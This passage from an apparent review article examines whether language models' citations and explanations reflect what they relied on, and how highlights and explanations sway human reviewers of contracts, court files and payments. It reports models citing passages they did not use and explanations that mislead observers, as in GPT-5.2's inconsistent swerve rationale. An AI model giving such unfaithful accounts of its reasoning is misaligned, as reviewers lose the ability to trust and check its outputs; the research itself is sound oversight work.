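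In one example of what the test detects, the researchers asked the model who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. It named Heath Ledger and cited an article about him. The researchers then added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the article about Ledger was still available.

Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge another reading of such cases. Once the words are in the plot summary, a model that cites it may be following the instruction to answer from the passages. The test also doesn't establish where the answer came from, since the model may have taken Ledger's name from the right article both times and changed only the citation. On either reading, matching words can lead a model to cite a passage other than the one it used. In the agreement whose schedule repeats clause 12, a checker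 could cite one copy after relying on the other.

### Answers from memory

Changing the fact itself gives more direct evidence of where an answer came from. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) chose a number, usually a date, that appeared in both the model's answer and the passages. They replaced it with a false one throughout the passages and asked the question again. If the model now gave the false number, it had used the passages; if it repeated the original, it had answered from memory.

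Six open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters drew 1.2 to 15.7 percent of their classifiable answers from memory. The four largest models attached a citation to 89 to 100 percent of these answers, about as often as to their other answers. A citation alone is therefore not evidence that the model used a document.

The rates depend on how the passages are edited. For Qwen2.5-7B, the share from memory was 4.6 percent when the researchers moved dates by 2 to 5 years, 8.2 percent for 18 to 40 years, and 16.3 percent for 120 to 200 years. A model may use a passage and still reject a date that is obviously wrong. An earlier version of the experiment left the original dates visible in the passages' titles, which roughly doubled the measured rates.

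Of the answers that Qwen2.5-7B could give without any passages, 13.2 percent came from memory, compared with 2.9 percent of the rest. This is mildly reassuring for contracts, since a model is unlikely to have memorised a private agreement. But it may have memorised a supplier's published template, and it has probably learned what such agreements usually contain, so it could report a standard term that the parties had changed.

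Abbas and colleagues also tried to detect answers from memory automatically, but software that checks whether a passage supports a claim did no better than chance. They argue that this is because a model that answers from memory picks a citation that agrees with its answer, so the check passes. That argument is sound for ordinary documents, but their experiment doesn't demonstrate it, because the edits had removed the true date from every passage. In all 35 of Qwen2.5-7B's answers from memory, the cited passage lacked the date that the model gave, so the software was missing plain mismatches that a careful reader would have caught.

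The best detector compared how likely the model was to produce the date with and without the passages. It scored 0.79 on average, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but at most 45 percent of its warnings were correct. The detector mostly measured whether the model knew the fact, but models often take a fact from the document even when they know it. Methods that delete a passage and measure the effect did worse. Abbas and colleagues think this is because another passage, or the model's memory, can still supply the answer. The duplicated schedule causes the same problem for deletion tests on contracts.

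### Legal verdicts when the question changes

*Cited but Not Consulted* (Sadhu, Arora and Seth, 2026) is the study closest to compliance work. The researchers told seven open models, with 8 to 70 billion parameters, to name the legal authority behind each verdict. Depending on the benchmark, the authority was an article of the European Convention on Human Rights, an area of law, a contractual obligation or an earlier case. The models named the right one in 66.7 to 100 percent of outputs. The researchers then changed the authority, kept the facts the same, and counted how often the verdict changed.

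| Benchmark | What changed | Verdict changed, all cases | Verdict changed, cases where the correct verdicts differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Court of Human Rights | The article the state may have violated | 31.0–65.5 percent | 21.4–53.3 percent |
| US Supreme Court | The area of law the case may belong to | 30.0–76.7 percent | 33.3–66.7 percent |
| ContractNLI (confidentiality agreements) | The obligation the agreement may contain | 43.3–50.0 percent | 50.0–66.7 percent |
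| CaseHOLD (excerpts from US judgments) | The name of a cited case | 0.0–21.7 percent | Not tested |

Each range runs from the lowest model's rate to the highest. Every model had 30 cases per comparison, so a single rate can easily be off by 15 to 20 percentage points. Not every model took every test.

Sadhu and colleagues conclude that a model naming an authority is a poor guide to whether its verdict depends on that authority. The part of this conclusion about naming is convincing. The instructions required the models to name an authority, and the models usually just restated the one from the question in their opening sentence, so a high naming rate mostly shows that they followed instructions.

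The verdict rates are harder to interpret, because two legal questions can have the same correct answer. A detention may violate neither Article 8, on private life, nor Article 3, on torture. In ContractNLI, the correct verdicts differed in only 12 of the 30 agreements, so a perfect model would have changed its verdict in 40 percent of cases. The models changed theirs in 43.3 to 50.0 percent. Qwen3-8B, for example, changed its verdict in 8 of the 12 agreements where it should have and in 5 of the 18 where it should not have.

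The last column of the table avoids this problem, because a model that answers both questions correctly must change its verdict in all of those cases. The best ContractNLI models did so in two-thirds of them. But this column covers only 10 to 12 agreements per model. With 8 changes in 12, the 95 percent interval runs from roughly 39 to 86 percent.

Ordinary mistakes would also produce many unchanged verdicts. Suppose a model answers each question correctly 75 percent of the time, and its mistakes on the two questions are independent. Its verdicts will differ when it gets both right or both wrong, which happens in

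$$0.75^2+0.25^2=0.625$$

or 62.5 percent of cases. The ContractNLI models were right in 57.7 to 76.7 percent of the cases they answered, so the results are about what one would expect from models that consider each question and often get it wrong. They are also compatible with models that sometimes ignore the question. The experiment can't separate the two.

One control suggests that the verdicts do respond to the law. Five models changed their verdicts in 13.8 to 23.3 percent of the human-rights cases when Sadhu and colleagues reworded the question without changing its meaning, and in 31.0 to 58.6 percent when they changed the article instead. The researchers ran this control on only one benchmark. The highest rate of changed verdicts in the study, 76.7 percent on the Supreme Court cases, came from the largest model, which was also the most accurate there, at 96.7 percent. Some of the low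 rates may therefore reflect weaker models.

The ContractNLI test has a further limit for a contract checker. The researchers kept the agreement the same but changed the obligation they asked about, from giving notice of compelled disclosure to not soliciting the other party's staff or customers. This shows whether the verdict depends on the question. To learn whether it also depends on the clause the model cites, they would have had to rewrite that clause, as in the edits to clause 12.

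In the CaseHOLD test, a model reads an excerpt from a judgment and chooses which of five statements describes the ruling in a case that the excerpt cites. The researchers changed only the name of that case, replacing it with "Doe v. Roe". The surrounding text may be enough to find the answer, so an unchanged choice may well be right. A compliance team would also want its checker to give the same answer when only the supplier's name changes.

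### Inside one model's decision to cite

Experiments on inputs and outputs don't show what inside a model leads it to add a citation. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) used activation patching to study this in Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. Activations are the numbers a model calculates at each layer for each word in a text. In patching, researchers copy some of these numbers from one run of the model into another and check whether the output changes.

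The two runs share a question, such as "What is the capital of Uganda?", and the start of an answer. In one run, the document states that Kampala is the capital of Uganda, and the model goes on to cite it. In the other, the document is irrelevant, and the model ends the sentence without a citation. The researchers measured how strongly the model preferred an opening square bracket, which begins a citation, to a full stop. They then copied activations from one part of the model at a time and calculated

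$$\text{score}=\frac{d_{\text{patched}}-d_{\text{irrelevant}}}{d_{\text{relevant}}-d_{\text{irrelevant}}}$$

where *d* is the preference for the bracket. Suppose *d* is 5 with the relevant document and −3 with the irrelevant one. If copying one set of activations into the second run raises *d* to 1, the score is 4/8, or 0.5, so that part of the model restored half of the difference.

Matching names were important. An early layer added information to the model's representation of "Uganda" in the document, and the model passed that information to the word "Uganda" in the question. The question was identical in both runs, but changing the activations at that one word was enough to restore or break the citation. The model seemed to have marked the name as one that also appeared in the document.

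Disrupting a single attention head, a component that moves information between words, removed more than 60 percent of the citation behaviour. Many other parts of the model also contributed, and no head could produce a citation alone.

If the model cites a document because it took the answer from it, its internal representation of the answer should be one of the main drivers of the citation. Van Dort and Heuss found that it was not. They suggest that the model may decide to cite by a shortcut that runs alongside the process of answering. Consistent with this idea, when they amplified by 20 percent the components that favour citations, the model added more than 90 percent of the citations it had wrongly left out, while its answers hardly changed.

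The case for two separate processes is incomplete because van Dort and Heuss did not trace how the model produces the answer, so they could not check how far the two processes overlap. They also report that signals from earlier layers gather at the end of the answer just before the model either cites or does not, so this position plays some part in citation. The patching covered one small model and single short documents that all followed the same sentence pattern.

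If a contract checker used the same shortcut, it would tend to answer a question about sub-processors by citing the clause headed "Sub-processors", regardless of what had decided its verdict. The citation would usually look right, because the relevant clause usually contains the matching word. It would be least reliable when the decisive text uses other words, such as a general clause on subcontracting or an annex that overrides clause 12.

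### Training models to cite what they use

Developers now train many models by reinforcement learning on tasks where software can check the answer. Khan and Bhuyan tested whether this training also improves citations. They compared Qwen2.5-7B with three search agents that other researchers had trained from it this way. None of the agents was measurably better at resisting planted words, and the experiment would probably have detected a change of about 7 percentage points. One agent, R-Search, was 3 points worse on the web-page questions.

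The likely reason is that the training rewarded correct answers and, for R-Search, good search steps, without any check on the citations. However, the comparison is limited because the researchers gave all the models the same five passages and switched off the agents' own searching, so the agents were not working as they had been trained to.

Khan and Bhuyan propose, but have not tried, adding the planting test to training and penalising the model whenever its citation follows the planted words. Their test always puts the words at the end of a passage, so a model might learn to ignore stray phrases there and otherwise cite as before. A developer would need a different test, such as changing a fact, to check whether the training had worked.

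*ATTRICITE* (2026) trains a model with 4 billion parameters to find the paper that a scientific author cited for a given passage. It rewards the model for naming the right paper, which is useful for finding sources but doesn't test whether an answer relied on them. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) uses "faithfulness" to mean that the cited passage supports the claim. A vendor that advertises faithful citations may mean only this, so a buyer should ask whether the vendor measured support or reliance.

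None of these studies shows that training has made a model cite what it used. Changing the procedure has somewhat better support, as when Tapwal and colleagues made a model finalize its evidence before scoring.

### What frontier models' explanations reveal

The citation experiments above did not include the strongest commercial models. Abbas and colleagues left them out because the team's detectors need probabilities that the companies do not reveal, although replacing a fact and asking again needs only ordinary access. *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5* (2026) covers a recent OpenAI model, but it concerns whether references can be verified, not whether the model relied on them.

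Better evidence exists on the explanations that such models write. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They reasoned that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case. For example, a model might decide whether a patient has heart disease and explain why. Other language models would then predict its answer for a patient who differed in one or two details, with and without the explanation.

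The researchers expressed the improvement as a share of the greatest improvement possible:

$$\text{gain}=\frac{\text{accuracy with explanation}-\text{accuracy without}}{1-\text{accuracy without}}$$

If observers are right 70 percent of the time without the explanation and 79 percent with it, they gain 9 of a possible 30 points, or 30 percent. The actual gains ranged from 11 to 37 percent, depending on the model. The explanations therefore carried information about how the models decide, which is evidence against dismissing everything a model writes about itself as invention.

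Much of that information did not depend on the model's knowledge of itself. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model that gave the same answer but came from another company or family. For the GPT-5 family, the gain fell only from 35.9 to 31.7 percent. The gain fell for every other family too, but by less. A sensible reason for an answer helps people predict similar answers even when a different model wrote it, and the model's own account adds a little more.

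About 5 to 15 percent of the explanations misled every observer into a wrong prediction, including 6 to 9 percent for the GPT-5, Claude and Gemini models with published figures. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car run into four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve and explained that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved. A contract checker would be misleading in the same way if it excused a clause from one supplier on a stated principle but flagged the same clause from another. A reviewer who saw only one of the two agreements would have no reason to doubt the explanation.

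People can benefit from such explanations too. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) showed participants a model's answer to a general-knowledge question and asked them to predict its answer to a modified version of the question. People and language models predicted better with the explanation. For the language models, explanations written after the answer helped about as much as step-by-step reasoning written before it. An explanation can therefore help with prediction even if it played no part in producing the answer. The study used older models, such as GPT-4.

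Patil (2025), in *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations*, found that the model DeepSeek-R1 mentioned more words pointing to a different answer in its explanations when it classified a text wrongly than when it classified one correctly. This pattern might help reviewers spot errors. But Patil identified those words with a separate, simpler classifier, so the result doesn't show which words DeepSeek-R1 itself relied on.

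Mayne and colleagues worked mainly with yes-or-no decisions about short profiles, which are more like credit applications than hundred-page agreements. But a compliance team could adapt their test to contracts. The team would show some colleagues a verdict with the cited clause and explanation, show others only the verdict, and ask both groups to predict the checker's verdict after a lawyer rewrites one clause. If the first group predicts no better than the second, the explanation did not help them understand how the checker decides.

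## What do highlights do to people who review documents?

Researchers can test how highlights change reviewers' decisions by showing some people an AI output with a highlight and others the same output without one. They should report accuracy separately for right and wrong outputs, because average accuracy can hide over-reliance, which means accepting an AI output that is wrong. If a highlight makes people accept more outputs of every kind, average accuracy will rise whenever most outputs are right, even though people also accept more of the wrong ones.

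### Highlighted answers, right and wrong

*HoT* (Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, 2025) reports the two separately. HoT stands for Highlighted Chain of Thought, a way of prompting a language model to repeat the question with the key facts marked, then write a step-by-step answer with the same facts marked. Software turns the marks into colours, so a reader can trace a number in the answer back to the question.

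The researchers chose 60 right and 60 wrong answers to arithmetic problems and to questions about short passages. They recruited 63 students to judge ten answers each. Some students saw the highlights, and the others saw the same text without them. Each student had two minutes per answer and could not use scratch paper or outside sources.

| | With highlights | Without highlights | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
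| Students' accuracy when the model was right | 84.48 percent | 78.82 percent | +5.66 points |
| Students' accuracy when the model was wrong | 54.83 percent | 72.21 percent | −17.38 points |
| Average time per answer | 47 seconds | 62 seconds | −15 seconds |

The highlights were persuasive. Students worked faster with them and accepted more answers, including wrong ones. They accepted about 45 percent of the wrong answers with highlights, compared with 28 percent without.

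The loss on wrong answers is better established than the gain on right ones, because individual students varied a lot. If the published spreads are standard deviations across students and the two groups were about equal in size, the 95 percent interval is roughly −7 to 18 points for the gain and 4 to 30 points for the loss.

The scoring may also have exaggerated both differences. When a student ran out of time, the researchers counted the response as a verdict of "incorrect", so the student gained credit if the answer was wrong and lost it if the answer was right. The students without highlights were slower, so they probably ran out of time more often.

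### The break-even point

Whether highlights like these help overall depends on how often the AI is wrong. If $w$ is the share of wrong outputs, highlights raise overall accuracy only when

$$5.66(1-w)-17.38w>0,\quad\text{that is, when}\quad w<\frac{5.66}{5.66+17.38}\approx0.246$$

Highlights therefore improve people's accuracy only if fewer than about 25 percent of outputs are wrong. Nguyen and colleagues estimate that highlights would raise accuracy by 3.3 points on average across 17 datasets. On most of these, the models are right at least 80 percent of the time. The exception is SpartQA, a set of questions about spatial relations, on which the models got only 59 to 72 percent right when using highlights. For SpartQA, the same estimate is a loss of about 2 points.

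Compliance flags are often far beyond the break-even point. In Atri's contract results, for example, the classifier was wrong about roughly 82 percent of the clauses it picked out. The next table applies the students' acceptance rates to 1,000 flags with that error rate.

| | Sound flags accepted (of 180) | Unfounded flags accepted (of 820) | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without highlights | 142 | 228 | 734 |
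| With highlights | 152 | 370 | 602 |

Highlights would lead reviewers to confirm ten more real breaches and accept 142 more unfounded flags. That could be worthwhile if a missed breach costs more than about 14 times as much as a wrongly accepted flag. A bank that risks a large fine for failing to report a suspicious customer might accept that, but a legal team that has to renegotiate a contract after every accepted flag probably would not.

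This calculation assumes that reviewers would accept the same share of wrong outputs as the students did, although half of the answers shown to the students were right. Someone who has dismissed hundreds of unfounded alerts will probably be more suspicious, with or without highlights. It is unknown how much of the effect would remain for such a reviewer.

The students' task also differs from document review. In one problem that misled students, a festival costs 420, the organiser has 90, and a youth club will pay a fifth of the cost. The model marked the right facts but did not subtract the club's share. In another, it multiplied 17 by 241 and got 4,100 instead of 4,097. The highlights could not expose these errors because they marked facts and the mistakes were in the reasoning. A lawyer checking clause 12 against Article 28(2) has an easier job in this respect, because the highlighted text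 is what the lawyer has to judge.

Students also accepted a wrong answer about a football match. The passage described three field goals by the same kicker in the fourth quarter, but the model highlighted only two of them and answered "two". Similarly, if clause 12 of a contract omits a right to object and clause 31 grants it, a reviewer who sees only clause 12 highlighted could miss clause 31.

### Law students checking court files

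A study of the Default Assistant, which checks debt-collection files for the court in Los Angeles, had a more encouraging result. Worledge and colleagues gave 66 law students 80 minutes of training and randomly assigned them to review cases with or without the tool. Each student reviewed 12 cases and had up to ten minutes for each. Students with the tool saw a recommendation on every legal requirement, an explanation, and quotations from the file.

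The students' accuracy on the average requirement was 5.3 percentage points higher, at about 94 percent compared with 88 percent. They also took 25.9 percent less time, or roughly 37 seconds per requirement instead of 49. The gains were largest where students had to search many pages for a specific fact.

| Requirement | Students alone | Default Assistant alone | Students with the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
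| Date of last payment, and whether the claim is in time | 78 percent | 87 percent | 88 percent |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 86 percent | 94 percent | 95 percent |
| Debtor's last known address | 85 percent | 89 percent | 92 percent |
| Match between the sum requested and the original complaint | 90 percent | 93 percent | 91 percent |

Worledge and colleagues measured over-reliance by counting the cases in which a student followed a wrong recommendation from the assistant while a student working alone got the same requirement right. They found a few such cases per requirement. Students still caught most of the assistant's errors, and the benefit of following its correct recommendations outweighed the harm from over-reliance.

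This is compatible with the results of the HoT experiment. The assistant was wrong in only 2 to 13 percent of cases, depending on the requirement, so even reviewers who trusted it too much would usually have been right. But most of its recommendations were "Satisfied", because most files met most requirements. A compliance flag corresponds only to "Not Satisfied", where errors may be much more common.

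When students working alone rejected a case over the date of last payment, the defect was real 41 percent of the time. With the assistant, this rose to 57 percent. For the balance at write-off, it rose from 30 to 57 percent. The assistant seems to have helped students drop unfounded objections, which is what a compliance team would want. But even with it, more than 40 percent of their rejections on these two points were unfounded. The numbers are also small, since only 14 of the 204 reviews in each group involved a real defect in the balance.

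The trial cannot show how much the quotations contributed, because students with the tool saw both recommendations and quotations, and the others saw neither. The recommendations alone might have produced the whole gain, or the quotations might have let students catch the errors. Measuring the quotations' effect would require a third group that saw only the recommendations.

Real court staff might also use the tool differently from the students. They have more experience but only about four minutes per case, so some might accept the recommendation without opening the quotation. But staff working that fast without the tool would also miss more, so it could help them more than it helped the students.

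### Faster reading with no change in accuracy

In *Building a Better Lawyer*, Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2024) tested highlights without an accompanying verdict. They recruited 206 students from nine US law schools to read three legal complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit, and answer questions about them. Some students got highlights, some got a one-sentence AI summary, some got both, and some got neither. The highlights came from the attention weights of the model that wrote the summaries, and words with more weight were shaded darker.

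Students with only highlights finished in 941 seconds on average, about 30 percent less than the 1,338 seconds for students without AI help. The summary alone saved no time, and students with both aids were slower than those with only highlights. Accuracy was between 85 and 88 percent in all four groups.

It is unclear why the highlights saved time. Students who had them did no better on questions whose answers were highlighted, so the highlights don't seem to have worked by pointing to the answers. Students with highlights also didn't rate their own performance significantly higher, though only 68 people answered that question.

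*Effects of XAI on Legal Process* (Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues, 2023) examines how the same 206 students read the documents ("XAI" means explainable AI). Software recorded every second which lines were on the screen. Students given a summary and highlights divided their time among the parts of each document in the same way as students given only a summary. In one of the three complaints, the highlights seem to have made students move through the text more uniformly.

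This is mildly reassuring for anyone who fears that reviewers will read only the highlighted passages. However, the software recorded what was on the screen, where highlighted and plain text can appear together. The analysis also left out the students who had highlights without a summary, the group that saved the 30 percent.

These experiments did not test over-reliance. Nielsen and colleagues used only complaints for which two attorneys had judged the AI summary good enough to publish, and the students did not have to accept or reject an AI verdict. The results therefore show that highlights can speed up the search for facts in a legal document, but not what happens when a highlight accompanies an unfounded flag.

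Highlights also do not always save time. Nielsen and colleagues report that in an earlier experiment by Branting and colleagues, attention-based highlights from a model that predicted legal outcomes did not demonstrably improve the speed or accuracy of people's decisions. That task was closer to reviewing a flag, because people had to make a decision and the highlights came from a model that predicted one.

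### Highlights compared with written reasons

Many contract tools show a written reason as well as a highlight. *AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared the two with 47 trained tutors and 48 people from an online panel. Participants judged whether a tutor's praise for a student was effective, for example because it mentioned the student's effort. The AI, a version of GPT-4, gave its verdict alone, with highlights, with written reasons, or with both. The researchers arranged for it to be right in 16 of every 20 cases.

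The table combines the results for tutors and panel members.

| What participants saw | Accuracy in all cases | Wrong decisions in cases where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI output | 71 percent | 53 percent |
| AI verdict only | 72 percent | 71 percent |
| Verdict and highlights | 73 percent | 72 percent |
| Verdict and written reasons | 74 percent | 77 percent |
| Verdict, highlights and written reasons | 75 percent | 78 percent |

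The AI's wrong verdicts increased people's errors more than its explanations did. People working alone were wrong on 53 percent of the cases the AI got wrong, so those cases were hard for them too. Seeing the AI's verdict raised their error rate by 18 percentage points. Written reasons raised it by about 6 more, a statistically significant increase, while the effect of highlights was too small to distinguish from chance. Neither kind of explanation significantly changed overall accuracy. The AI alone would have scored 80 percent, better than people did with any of its explanations.

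These highlights misled people much less than those in the HoT experiment, and neither study explains why. HoT's colours may have been more misleading because they linked the steps of an argument to their sources, which could make the argument look checked, while the highlights in the tutoring study only marked phrases in a short text. The tutoring study could also have missed a moderate effect, because each participant saw only four wrong verdicts per condition.

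Highlights also made people slower here. Participants took 6 or 7 seconds per case on average with the verdict alone, and 11 to 13 with highlights. People needed only about 7 seconds to judge a case without any help, so highlights could save little searching. A hundred-page agreement, like the legal complaints, requires more searching, so highlights are more likely to save time there.

Trained tutors followed the AI less than the panel members did. With highlights, tutors were wrong in 65 percent of the cases the AI got wrong, compared with 79 percent for the panel. But the tutors were less accurate overall, because they also rejected more of the AI's correct verdicts. Their scepticism would be an advantage where most flags are unfounded.

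### Evidence that people can open

Written reasons can also discourage people from checking the evidence. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to assess an AI fact-checker's verdicts on eight claims, half of which the AI had judged wrongly. Participants could use each verdict or say that the claim needed more research. Everyone saw the verdict with a certainty score and could open two evidence documents on the same screen. One group also saw reasons for the verdict, another saw reasons for the AI's uncertainty, and a control group saw no reasons.

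| | Reasons for the verdict | Reasons for the uncertainty | No reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the verdict when it was right | 76 percent | 71 percent | 73 percent |
| Used the verdict when it was wrong | 39 percent | 32 percent | 36 percent |
| Opened all the evidence documents | 57 percent | 55 percent | 83 percent |

People who were shown reasons for the AI's verdict were much less likely to open all the evidence, though this did not measurably harm their decisions. The difference in checking was statistically significant, but the differences in how often people used the verdict were not.

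Warren and colleagues suggest that access to the evidence protected people from the over-reliance that other studies have found when AI systems give explanations. This is plausible, but the experiment had no comparison group without access to the evidence. It does show that people will look at evidence when it is close at hand. All but three of the 208 participants opened at least one document, whereas in the earlier studies that the paper cites, people followed links to outside sources only 10 to 28 percent of the time. Reviewers will probably check a flag more often if a contract tool opens clause 12 beside it than if the tool only gives the clause number.

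### Evidence without a verdict

If the verdict causes most of the over-reliance, a tool could show the evidence without the verdict. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tried this at Google DeepMind. People from an online panel checked whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. An AI assistant searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about them and reached a verdict. The researchers showed different parts of this output to different groups of about 70 people.

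The sentences of most interest were 280 on which the assistant had low confidence. It was right on about 60 percent of these, fewer than people working alone got right. This makes the test harder than most, and more like a compliance queue in which many flags are wrong.

People did best when they saw search results and selected quotations without the assistant's reasoning or verdict. When the assistant's hidden verdict was right, their accuracy rose from 71.3 to 79.3 percent. When it was wrong, their accuracy was 64.0 percent, compared with 61.5 percent for people without help, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Because this form of help did no measurable harm when the AI was wrong, it has no break-even point.

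When people also saw the assistant's reasoning and verdict, their accuracy rose to 86 percent where the assistant was right, but they did significantly worse than people without help where it was wrong. These effects roughly cancelled out, so the complete output did not significantly improve overall accuracy. People also over-relied on the assistant when they saw only its verdict and a confidence score.

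The quotations may have helped even when the assistant was wrong, because an assistant can find the right evidence and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. If its search of a contract finds both clause 12 and clause 31, the reviewer has what they need, even if the assistant misreads how the clauses fit together. A search that finds only clause 12 would be more dangerous, whether or not the assistant also gives a verdict.

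The advantage did not last into a later round, when people from the same panel had become better at the task. Unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1 to 82.7 percent, and the quotations no longer made a significant difference on the difficult ones. The full output, with verdict and confidence score, now made people less accurate than they were without help. Compliance reviewers do the same work every day, so a trial with newcomers may overstate the benefit for experienced staff.

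Hiding the verdict is also difficult when reviewers see only flagged documents, because they know the AI flagged everything in the queue. A team could avoid this by mixing in some unflagged agreements, or by showing the passages relevant to each rule for every agreement, without saying which ones the AI considers unlawful. Both options require more reading, so they suit a sample of the work better than all of it.

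### Random citations and misleading explanations

A citation can increase trust even if it has nothing to do with the answer. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, invited 303 people to ask a chatbot their own questions and rate their trust in its replies. Each reply had zero, one or five citations. Some people saw links relevant to the reply, and others saw random links from earlier participants' questions.

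People trusted replies with citations more, even when the citations were random, though they trusted replies with random citations less than those with relevant ones. They trusted replies with five citations no more than replies with one.

Participants could see a link's address by moving the mouse over its number, but they did this for only 193 of the 1,976 replies with citations, or about 10 percent. Those who checked tended to trust the reply less. People who already doubted a reply had more reason to check it, however, so this does not prove that checking lowered their trust.

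Ding and colleagues measured trust, not accuracy, so their experiment doesn't show whether random citations made people accept false answers. Reviewers who must defend their decisions would presumably check citations more often. Still, a contract tool that shows only the reference "clause 12" may gain some trust from it before anyone reads the clause.

Bad highlights can also do direct harm. According to Nguyen and colleagues, Ramírez and colleagues (2019) found that good highlights saved people time when they classified texts, while low-quality ones made them less accurate. Chen and colleagues summarise an image-labelling study in which the AI sometimes gave a flawed explanation for a correct label. Most participants did not doubt the label and tried to reconcile the explanation with it. Misleading visual cues were often more persuasive than errors in written explanations, and the two together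 could doubly mislead people. People were more likely to question the AI when its visual and written explanations contradicted each other.

A contradiction between a highlight and the tool's written explanation is useful to a reviewer. If the tool highlights clause 9, on invoicing, but its explanation is about sub-processors, the reviewer has good reason to look again. A vendor that adjusts the highlight to match the explanation would make the screen tidier but remove this warning.

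### Which words make people override the AI

The choice of highlighted words can change how often people reject an AI output without making them better at deciding which outputs to reject. ScienceBlog's *AI Decision Explanations May Not Improve Human Oversight, Study Finds* describes an experiment by Maria De-Arteaga's team at the University of Texas at Austin. An AI predicted from online biographies whether people were teachers or professors, and participants could override its predictions. The highlights marked job-relevant words for some participants and gender-related words for others.

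Participants were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override the AI when the highlights marked gender-related words. But these overrides were no more accurate than those of participants who saw job-related words, and neither kind of highlight made participants more accurate than no explanation did. Those who saw job-related words often assumed the AI had no gender bias, and overrode it less.

Contract reviewers could likewise dismiss a sound flag because the system highlighted the footer, or trust the system too much because it highlighted clause 12. In both cases the highlight affects the reviewer's opinion of the system, and that opinion is a poor guide to whether this particular flag is right.

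### Would faithful highlights lead to better decisions?

None of these experiments varied whether an explanation was faithful while keeping it equally plausible. Ding and colleagues came close to the reverse by comparing relevant citations with random ones, which varied plausibility but not faithfulness. Even the relevant citations were unfaithful, because a search engine looked for matching pages only after ChatGPT had written the reply.

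A small study by Norkute and colleagues (2021), which Nielsen and colleagues describe, compared highlights from different sources. Two legally trained employees checked AI summaries of complaints. Highlights based on the model's attention weights cut their time from 148 to 83 seconds per document. Highlights that software added afterwards, by marking words that also appeared in the summary, saved no time.

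Faithfulness may not explain the difference. Only the attention weights played a part in producing the summary, but the two methods also marked different words, and attention weights may not show what a model relied on. The study had only two participants and did not score the quality of their work.

A proper trial would need careful design, because the faithfulness of a highlight cannot affect a reviewer's decision on a single flag if everything the reviewer sees is identical. Suppose one contract checker flags an agreement because of clause 12, another flags it because of the template, and both highlight clause 12. The reviewer sees the same screen either way and has no basis for deciding differently.

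Over many flags, faithful highlights could help, because they would sometimes mark a footer and so expose the shortcut. A trial that made all the highlights equally plausible would remove these odd ones and miss one of the main ways faithfulness might help. The gender-word experiment is a reason for caution, since people noticed the suspicious words but did not make better decisions.

Researchers could therefore give two groups the same long series of agreements, one with faithful highlights and the other with merely plausible ones, and record how many sound and unfounded flags each group accepted. Afterwards, they could ask both groups to predict the system's verdict on agreements in which a lawyer had corrected clause 12 or replaced the template. Mayne and colleagues made a similar comparison with language models as the observers and found that a model's own explanations helped only slightly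 more than another model's. The trial could test whether human reviewers would gain even that much from faithful highlights.

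## Do explained data points help people who review transactions and credit?

None of the experiments with documents isolated the effect of a faithful highlight. An experiment on card payments comes a little closer to doing so, because it gave professional reviewers some explanations that had no connection to the model's score. In transaction and credit review, an explanation is usually a short list of data points, such as the age of a customer's account.

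### Three fraud analysts and 1,300 payments

Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, studied three professional fraud analysts who reviewed payments to an online retailer. A model scored each payment's risk of fraud, and the analysts handled the payments the model was uncertain about. The researchers chose 1,300 of these payments so that half were fraudulent.

The analysts reviewed 200 payments with only the transaction details, such as the shipping address, and another 200 with those details and the model's score. They then reviewed 300 with each of three kinds of explanation: LIME, SHAP, and TreeInterpreter, a method for models built from decision trees. Each explanation listed the six data points with the highest importance scores, showing those that raised the risk in red and those that lowered it in green.

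| What the analysts saw | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Legitimate payments declined | Time per payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Details only | 62.0 percent | 35.9 percent | 15.7 percent | 59.5 seconds |
| Details and score | 51.0 percent | 25.0 percent | 19.6 percent | 44.6 seconds |
| Details, score and LIME | 58.6 percent | 27.0 percent | 10.1 percent | 50.3 seconds |
| Details, score and SHAP | 59.7 percent | 31.1 percent | 12.0 percent | 45.7 seconds |
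| Details, score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5 percent | 25.6 percent | 12.7 percent | 43.0 seconds |

The score made the analysts faster but less accurate, though the loss of accuracy was significant only at the 10% level (p = 0.08). Explanations seemed to recover much of the loss, but that gain could have been chance, and no explanation brought accuracy back to the level the analysts reached with the details alone.

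The methods often gave different explanations for the same payment. On average, SHAP and TreeInterpreter shared 53 percent of their six data points, while LIME and TreeInterpreter shared only 23.5 percent. One data point appeared in almost 90 percent of LIME's explanations, which may be why the analysts liked LIME least.

### The same analysts under more realistic conditions

Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning*, repeated the experiment with the same retailer and analysts, using payments the analysts had not seen before. This time 15 percent of the payments were fraudulent, the true rate among payments sent for review. Analysts could also escalate a payment to a senior colleague, as they can at work. Each condition had 500 payments.

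The researchers also changed the measure of success from accuracy to money. Their main measure, percent dollar regret, is the revenue lost through wrong decisions as a share of what perfect decisions would have earned. With the values they chose, it comes to

$$\text{regret}=\frac{0.8\,D+3\,M}{4\,L}$$

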